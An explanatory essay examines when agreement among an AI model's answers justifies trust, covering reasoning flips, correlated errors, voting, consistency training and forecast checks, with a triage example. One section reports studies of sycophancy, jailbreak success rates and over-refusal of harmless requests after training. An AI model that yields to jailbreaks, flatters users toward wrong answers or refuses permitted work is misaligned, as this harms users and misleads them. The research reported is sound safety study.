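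The small number of attempts matters most for the results by type of question. Reasoning mode raised accuracy on questions about social intent by 27 points for GPT-5.4 and 33 for Opus. It lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 27 points on questions that invite popular misconceptions about physics, and Opus's by 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word. Tang calls this an "overthinking paradox", in which deliberation leads a model to abandon a correct first answer. But each type has only five questions, each attempted three times, so one answer out of 15 accounts for 6.7 points. GPT-5.4's loss amounts to four answers and Opus's to three, and Opus's three could all come from one question. GPT-5.4 also gained 13 points on the scope questions, where Opus lost 20. The results show that reasoning mode does not help everywhere, but they are not enough to predict where it will lower accuracy.

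### When reasoning overturns a right answer

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Thinking in a Crowd*. They gave 6,828 science and language questions to two small models, Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, with reasoning mode off and on, and compared the two modes question by question.

| Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 10.91% | 20.45% |
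| Right | Wrong | 1.05% | 7.50% |
| Right | Right | 85.31% | 62.60% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.72% | 9.45% |

Reasoning corrected about 80% of Qwen's wrong answers and made about 1% of its right answers wrong. For Hunyuan, the figures were 68% and 11%. Almost all of Qwen's changes were improvements, but more than a quarter of Hunyuan's were for the worse. A flip rate alone would not distinguish corrections from new errors.

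Zhao and colleagues examined cases where reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one and found no single cause. In their reasoning chains, both models often focused on a minor detail or misapplied a correct rule. Hunyuan also invented facts more often. The researchers describe these cases as explicit reasoning overriding a correct intuition.

When a model answers correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it, the first answer may sometimes have been a lucky guess. A model that guesses between two options in both modes is as likely to go from right to wrong as to be wrong both times. Each model was wrong both times more often than it went from right to wrong, so guessing could in principle account for all of these changes. It probably doesn't, since some questions have more than two options and some repeated errors are real misconceptions. The researchers do not report reruns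 within each mode, which would show how many of the changes were noise.

The main experiment added short notes to the prompt, some of them false. One question was which figure of speech appears in the remark that nobody goes to a restaurant any more because it is too crowded. The answer is a paradox, but a false note defined a paradox as an exaggeration. With two false notes, Qwen's accuracy fell from 86% to 75% without reasoning and from 96% to 77% with it. Hunyuan's fell from 70% to 64% without reasoning and from 83% to 62% with it.

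Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the harm from false information. Misleading notes did reduce accuracy more when the models reasoned, even in proportion to where each model started. But with those notes, Qwen was still slightly more accurate with reasoning than without it, and Hunyuan was only one point less accurate. The notes therefore mostly cancelled the benefit of reasoning rather than making it a clear disadvantage. The size of the drop in accuracy is a better measure of steadiness than the final score, because it shows how much the verdict depends on the accompanying text. By that measure, both models were less steady when they reasoned.

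### Different tasks, different answers

Longer reasoning is most likely to steady a model's answers when the model can check its work from the text of the question, as in arithmetic or in applying an explicit rule. In those cases it can reduce both repeated and scattered mistakes. It is less likely to help when the model starts from wrong information, such as a misread picture or a false note in the prompt. On brainteasers, the average score can rise with little increase in the share of questions that the model always gets right.

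Triage is hard to place among these because measuring error incoherence requires a right answer, and without a hospital protocol there is none. Only the variance can be measured. Hägele and colleagues had the same difficulty with their open-ended safety questions, for which they could measure only how much the answers differed in meaning. The answers differed more on questions that led to longer reasoning, but this compares different questions, so it does not show how a larger reasoning budget would affect answers to the same question. When models reasoned, their preferences became more consistent, but the improvement was uneven and almost absent on contested subjects such as religion and personal freedom.

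The doctor could run her question 20 times on a low reasoning budget and 20 times on a high one, then compare how often two runs at the same budget disagree. If the model chooses B in 14 of the low-budget runs and 19 of the high-budget runs, the chance that two different runs disagree falls from 44% to 10%. The model's verdict would then be steadier at the higher budget, and it would be just as steady if those 19 verdicts were for A.

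## When does agreement justify trusting a decision?

Suppose the doctor asks a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, such as whether the hospital's written protocol gives the bed to patient B. She has one model answer it using five reasoning strategies, each of which is right 80% of the time. If the strategies' errors are independent, at least three of the five are right on 94% of such questions. All five are right on 33% (0.8⁵) and all five are wrong on 0.03% (0.2⁵), so a unanimous answer is almost certainly right.

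Now suppose the model has a blind spot that makes all five strategies give the same wrong answer on 15% of questions. On the other 85%, their errors are independent and each strategy is right 94% of the time, which keeps its overall accuracy at 80%. The majority is nearly always right outside the blind spot, so it is right on about 85% of all questions. All five strategies give the right answer on 63% of questions and the same wrong answer on 15%, so a unanimous answer is right 63 times in 78, or 81% of the time.

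| | Independent errors | Shared error on 15% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each strategy is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two strategies agree | 68% | 91% |
| All five agree | 33% | 78% |
| The majority is right | 94% | 85% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 99.9% | 81% |
| The majority is right when the vote is split | 91% | 99% |

With the blind spot, the strategies agree far more often, but a unanimous answer is hardly more reliable than a single strategy's. A split vote is a better sign than a unanimous one, because the vote splits only on questions outside the blind spot. In practice, one strategy in five might escape a blind spot. But the doctor still can't tell from the amount of agreement which column describes her case. To tell, she needs to know how often the strategies are wrong together, which she can measure only on questions whose answers she already knows.

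Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth:

effective votes = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. In the example with the blind spot, ρ is 0.71, so the five strategies are worth 1.3 votes. A thousand strategies with the same correlation would be worth 1.4. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the share of right votes, which falls towards p(1 − p)ρ as voters join and never below it.

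### Why strategies share mistakes

All the strategies use the same network, so a fact missing from its training data, or a popular mistake repeated there, affects reasoning, reflecting and voting alike. The strategies also share the same prompt, including any false note in it, and the same biases, such as the tendency to answer "true" that made ChatGPT wrong about most of the unsupported hypotheses in Cicek and colleagues' study.

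Zhao and colleagues' comparison of reasoning modes gives a rough measure of how often errors overlap. Qwen3-8B was wrong in both modes on 2.7% of questions, compared with the 0.5% expected if its errors in the two modes were unrelated. For Hunyuan-7B, the figures were 9.5% and 5.1%. Some of this overlap arises because some questions are harder than others, but the cause doesn't matter when counting votes.

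Rerunning one strategy has the same limitation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi estimates, which are rough estimates of a quantity. A model's answers to the same question shared an error specific to that question. Once the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between answers, so averaging many runs removes those errors but leaves the shared one.

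Different models also shared much of that error. The average errors of two models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that give less weight to extreme quantities. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging 15 models would have reduced them by a factor of 3.9 (the square root of 15), but on one set of questions averaging did not reduce them at all. A faulty answer key could create the same pattern, so the researchers audited theirs. They flagged 5.5% of the questions, too few to account for most of the shared error.

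Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same problem on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain why accurate models shared more errors, because they would agree on right answers that the key marks as wrong.

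A second model is therefore a better check than a second strategy on the same model, but it is far from an independent opinion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. (Someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best might still prefer the vote.)

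### Does reasoning make wrong answers more alike?

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with themselves, with reasoning mode on and off. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same:

Σ n_a(n_a − 1)/(n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that gave the particular wrong answer a. If six of the eight answers are wrong, four of them saying 12 and two saying 15, the chance is (12 + 2)/30, or 47%.

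This chance was higher with reasoning on for both models on all five benchmarks. The typical rise was 13 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, for example, it rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. The rise also appeared when Althoubi kept only the questions that both modes had got wrong at least twice, so the harder set of errors left by reasoning does not fully explain it. Several of the differences are small enough to be random variation, and the ten comparisons come from only two closely related models, but all ten showed a rise.

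With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but their wrong answers agreed with each other more. Agreement between the eight answers was also a slightly worse guide to correctness. For the smaller model on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the chance that a right answer had more agreement behind it than a wrong one was 92% with reasoning on and 95% with it off. Althoubi compared wrong answers only within each mode, so the study doesn't measure how often a direct answer and a reasoned answer make the same mistake.

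### When a vote helps

Voting over sampled chains can help even when a model is usually wrong. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the right answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong one. Suppose 30% of a model's chains reach the right answer to a sum and the other 70% scatter over dozens of wrong numbers. With enough chains, the right number wins the vote. But if the same question offers four options and 40% of the chains choose the same wrong one, that option wins.

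The doctor's question has only two options, so all the wrong chains give the same answer. Voting helps her if each chain has more than a 50% chance of being right and hurts her if it has less. If each of 41 chains has a 40% chance of being right, the majority has only about a 10% chance.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers the chance of a right answer. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times. Voting lowered that chance on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama.

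These two results are compatible because most of the losses were small and some of the gains were large. Voting can lower accuracy by only 10 points on a question that a model answers correctly 10% of the time, but can raise it by 60 points on one that the model answers correctly 40% of the time, if the errors are spread over the three wrong options. The models' accuracy was also close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the right answer was seldom the one they gave most often. Someone who will ask many questions and can't tell which ones voting will help should go by the average result, which is slightly better with voting.

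Bahuguna then tried to tell them apart by how strongly a model's answers agreed, and failed. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right only 53% of the time and Llama's only 29%. Larger models may have the same problem. Althoubi cites a result by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA Diamond when more than 80% of its answers agreed. However, students submitted the runs behind that figure without recording the exact model version.

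Weighting each vote by the model's confidence doesn't solve this. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Voting works better on mathematics, where wrong answers can differ from one another. In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for models that didn't. *Inclusion-of-Thoughts* (Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with a single chain of thought on three small open models. Voting raised accuracy on both mathematics sets for all three. On elementary science questions, it raised accuracy by 3 points for one model and lowered it by 3 and 5 points for the other two. The single chain used greedy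 decoding and the votes used random sampling, so the losses may come from the sampling. Voting also used about 4.6 times as many tokens as the single chain.

### Giving each voter a different strategy

If chains from one prompt share errors, a natural remedy is to have each voting chain reason differently. Nitarach tested this on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which made eight attempts at each problem. In the ordinary version, all eight attempts had the same instructions. In the mixed versions, some had instructions to start with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem before solving it.

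The ordinary version solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Three mixtures of strategies, each run once, solved 40, 40 and 38. When all eight attempts used the same alternative strategy, the score was 37 with small cases, 39 with working backwards and 36 with classifying. Nitarach concludes that diversity makes the results worse, but the ordinary version's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 between runs, so the mixtures can't be distinguished from it. The experiment is good evidence that mixing strategies brings no large gain here, but weak evidence that it does harm.

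A single lucky run can make an instruction look better than it is. When told to write code first, the model solved 41 problems on the first run, which looked like an improvement, but 38 and 34 on the next two.

Lai and colleagues had more success rewording the question. They had each of 12 open models solve school mathematics problems in the original wording and in four rewritten versions, then took the most common of the five answers. Every model was more accurate this way than with a single answer to the original, rising from 79.7% to 83.8% for the smaller Llama 3.1 and from 94.0% to 94.8% for the larger. Because they compared five answers with one, ordinary voting over five reasoning chains for the original wording might have achieved much of the same gain.

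Using a mixture of strategies is not clearly more accurate than running the best one repeatedly, but it is still useful for checking whether the verdict depends on the strategy.

### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer can also try to train away the disagreement. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested two ways of doing this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025). They wanted models to ignore irrelevant text, either a user's remark in favour of a wrong answer or a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

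Both methods use two prompts, a clean one and an altered one that adds the irrelevant text to the same request. In the first, researchers train the model to give the altered prompt the same answer it gave the clean one. In the second, they train the model so that its activations on the altered prompt match those on the clean one. Neither method needs an answer key, because the model's own response to the clean prompt is the target.

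The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, without lowering accuracy on general-knowledge questions. The first method was much more effective against jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while far more attacks still succeeded after the second method. But the first method also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. The model answered 75.5% of these after the first method and 88.3% after the second.

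Consistency training works when the model behaves well on the clean prompt and badly on the altered one. Irpan and colleagues warn that it can otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, and for the jailbreak experiments they kept only requests the model had refused in their clean form. For sycophancy, they note that their method, unlike an earlier one, also enforces consistency on questions the model gets wrong.

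Nobody in that study trained a model to agree across reasoning strategies, and all the Gemini results are with reasoning off. But the same method could be used for this, with the direct answer as the target for the reasoned one or the reverse. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions when it answers directly, and training makes its other four strategies copy that answer. All five would then agree on every question but still be wrong on 20% of them, and disagreement would no longer reveal any of those errors. The reasoned answer would be a better target on arithmetic, where reasoning usually helps. On the triage dilemma, the developer would have to choose a target without knowing which verdict is better.

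### Checks on forecasts

A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether contradictions between a model's forecasts predict how accurate it will be. They checked the forecasts against ten rules of probability. The simplest is that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Another is that the chance of P multiplied by the chance of Q given P must equal the chance of both.

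For example, a model might give the doctor three estimates for patient B: a 70% chance that he survives, a 50% chance that he goes home within a month if he survives, and a 50% chance of both. Given the first two, the third should be 35%.

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues imagined a trader who bets against the forecasts and calculated the profit that the trader could guarantee whatever happened. If a model gives an event the probability a and its opposite the probability b, the profit is

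−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The inconsistency score is zero when the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite add up to 1. For probabilities of 50% and 60%, the score is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for a failed check. By that standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the time on questions from forecasting websites.

They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

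| Check | Forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Same question, reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency predicted accuracy, but how well depended on the check. Rewording and reversal, the easiest checks to run, were weak predictors of accuracy on the news questions. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes both, whereas keeping conditional probabilities consistent probably takes some understanding of how events are related. The correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and they may partly reflect general ability, since models that do better on one task tend to do better on others. Error rates on an ordinary knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, almost as strongly as all ten checks together.

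The correlation between consistency and accuracy is across forecasters, so it helps someone choose between models but doesn't show whether a particular forecast is right. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to obey a rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule but didn't reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. For example, if a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, the natural adjustment is to 50% each, but the event may still be nearly certain. Consistency imposed afterwards isn't evidence of accuracy, as it would be if it came from the model's understanding of the subject.

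### Cases that divided the judges

Some court cases have an official answer that experts still disagree about. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in five paragraphs, changed the names and presented both sides' best arguments with equal strength. Three other models then reasoned step by step and decided who should win, 20 times per case at temperature 0.

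| Model | Gave both verdicts at least once | Agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% of cases | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% of cases | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% of cases | 46.4% |

These models are several generations old, and current ones may not be as unstable. The relation between stability and accuracy is more informative. Claude gave the same verdict all 20 times on 447 cases. On each of the other 53, it agreed with the court at least once and at most 19 times. It agreed with the court 52.9% of the time overall, so its unanimous verdicts must have matched the court's in between 48% and 59% of cases, which is little better than a coin toss.

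Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that Claude and GPT-4o did slightly better than chance, with a margin of error of about 1 point. That margin was calculated as if each model's 10,000 answers were independent, but they cover only 500 cases, and a model's answers to the same case are mostly identical. A more realistic margin is about 4 points, so none of the three models was clearly different from 50%. The summaries were also meant to be evenly balanced, which removes much of the information a good lawyer would use to predict the result.

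The models agreed with each other in 70 to 79% of comparisons, far more often than with the court. Using agreement among all three to check a decision would mostly have shown that they interpreted the summary in the same way. Something in the summaries may have pushed them towards one side, or they may have learned similar patterns from similar texts.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that a model had given to the same case and found no unsound analysis. In one case about commercial speech, the verdict depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it didn't.

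### One verdict or the spread?

Even the court's decision is a doubtful answer key for such cases, since one of three judges rejected it. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a commentary on language models in legal practice, notes that when the law allows several approaches, some or all of a model's differing answers may be viable. Comparing them with a lawyer's answer does not settle which are viable, because another lawyer might answer differently. The triage dilemma is similar if the hospital has no protocol. In these cases, agreement can't show that a verdict is correct, and disagreement can mean that the model's judgement is unstable, that the question has more than one defensible answer, or both.

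The doctor can ask the software for a single verdict or for the spread, such as "B in 11 of 20 runs". A single verdict hides how close the result was, especially after a large vote. If each run has a 55% chance of choosing B, the majority of 1,001 runs will be B 99.9% of the time.

The spread of answers across runs is more informative, but it is easy to misread. "B in 14 runs of 20" describes how one model behaves under one prompt. It doesn't mean that 70% of doctors would choose B, or that B has a 70% chance of being right. The spread should also be reported separately for each strategy. If the model picks B in 19 of 20 direct runs and in 2 of 20 reasoned ones, the pooled result is 21 to 19, which looks like indecision even though the model's answers are consistent within each strategy.

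Someone still has to allocate the bed, and acting on whichever verdict the latest run produces would be the worst way to do it, because two patients in the same position could get different treatment by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge, James Shull, who decided a child custody case by tossing a coin; the state's Supreme Court removed him from office. Forcing one verdict and applying it to every similar patient avoids that unfairness, but it also turns a slight lean in the model into a policy that nobody chose. It would be better for the model to report how its verdicts split across runs and the main arguments on each side, and for the people responsible to settle the rule. The model can then apply that rule, and the hospital can use it to mark the model's verdicts as right or wrong.

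### Before relying on a model

Someone about to rely on a model's verdict can check it in five steps:

1. **Rerun the question.** Ask it 20 times with the same wording and strategy, each time in a new conversation. Even 20 identical verdicts leave room for the model to give the other one up to about 14% of the time.
2. **Change the strategy.** Ask another 20 times with a different one, such as reasoning first instead of answering directly, and keep the wording of the question the same.
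3. **Reverse the question.** Ask which patient should go without the bed, swap the order of the patients, and swap any detail that should not matter. The verdict should follow the patient's situation and ignore the label and the position.
4. **Compare the difference with run noise.** If B wins 17 of 20 direct runs and 13 of 20 reasoned ones, the excess disagreement is only about 2 points and could easily be chance. If B wins only 4 of the reasoned runs, the excess is 41 points and the strategy clearly matters.
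5. **Check against outside evidence.** Collect past cases with known answers, run the same strategies on them, and count how often the verdict was right when all the strategies agreed.

The first four steps can give a reason to distrust the verdict. If they don't, the doctor knows the verdict is steady, but the strategies may still all be making the same mistake, which only the fifth step can detect. If the strategies agreed on 80 past cases and were right on 65 of them, a unanimous verdict is right about 81% of the time, give or take 9 points. She can compare that with the hospital staff's accuracy on the same cases.

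If no past cases have known answers, the doctor can still check parts of the verdict. She can compare the survival figures with their source and ask a colleague who has not seen the model's answer to judge the case separately. If the colleague disagrees, the doctor should treat the case as open, no matter how many of the model's runs agreed.
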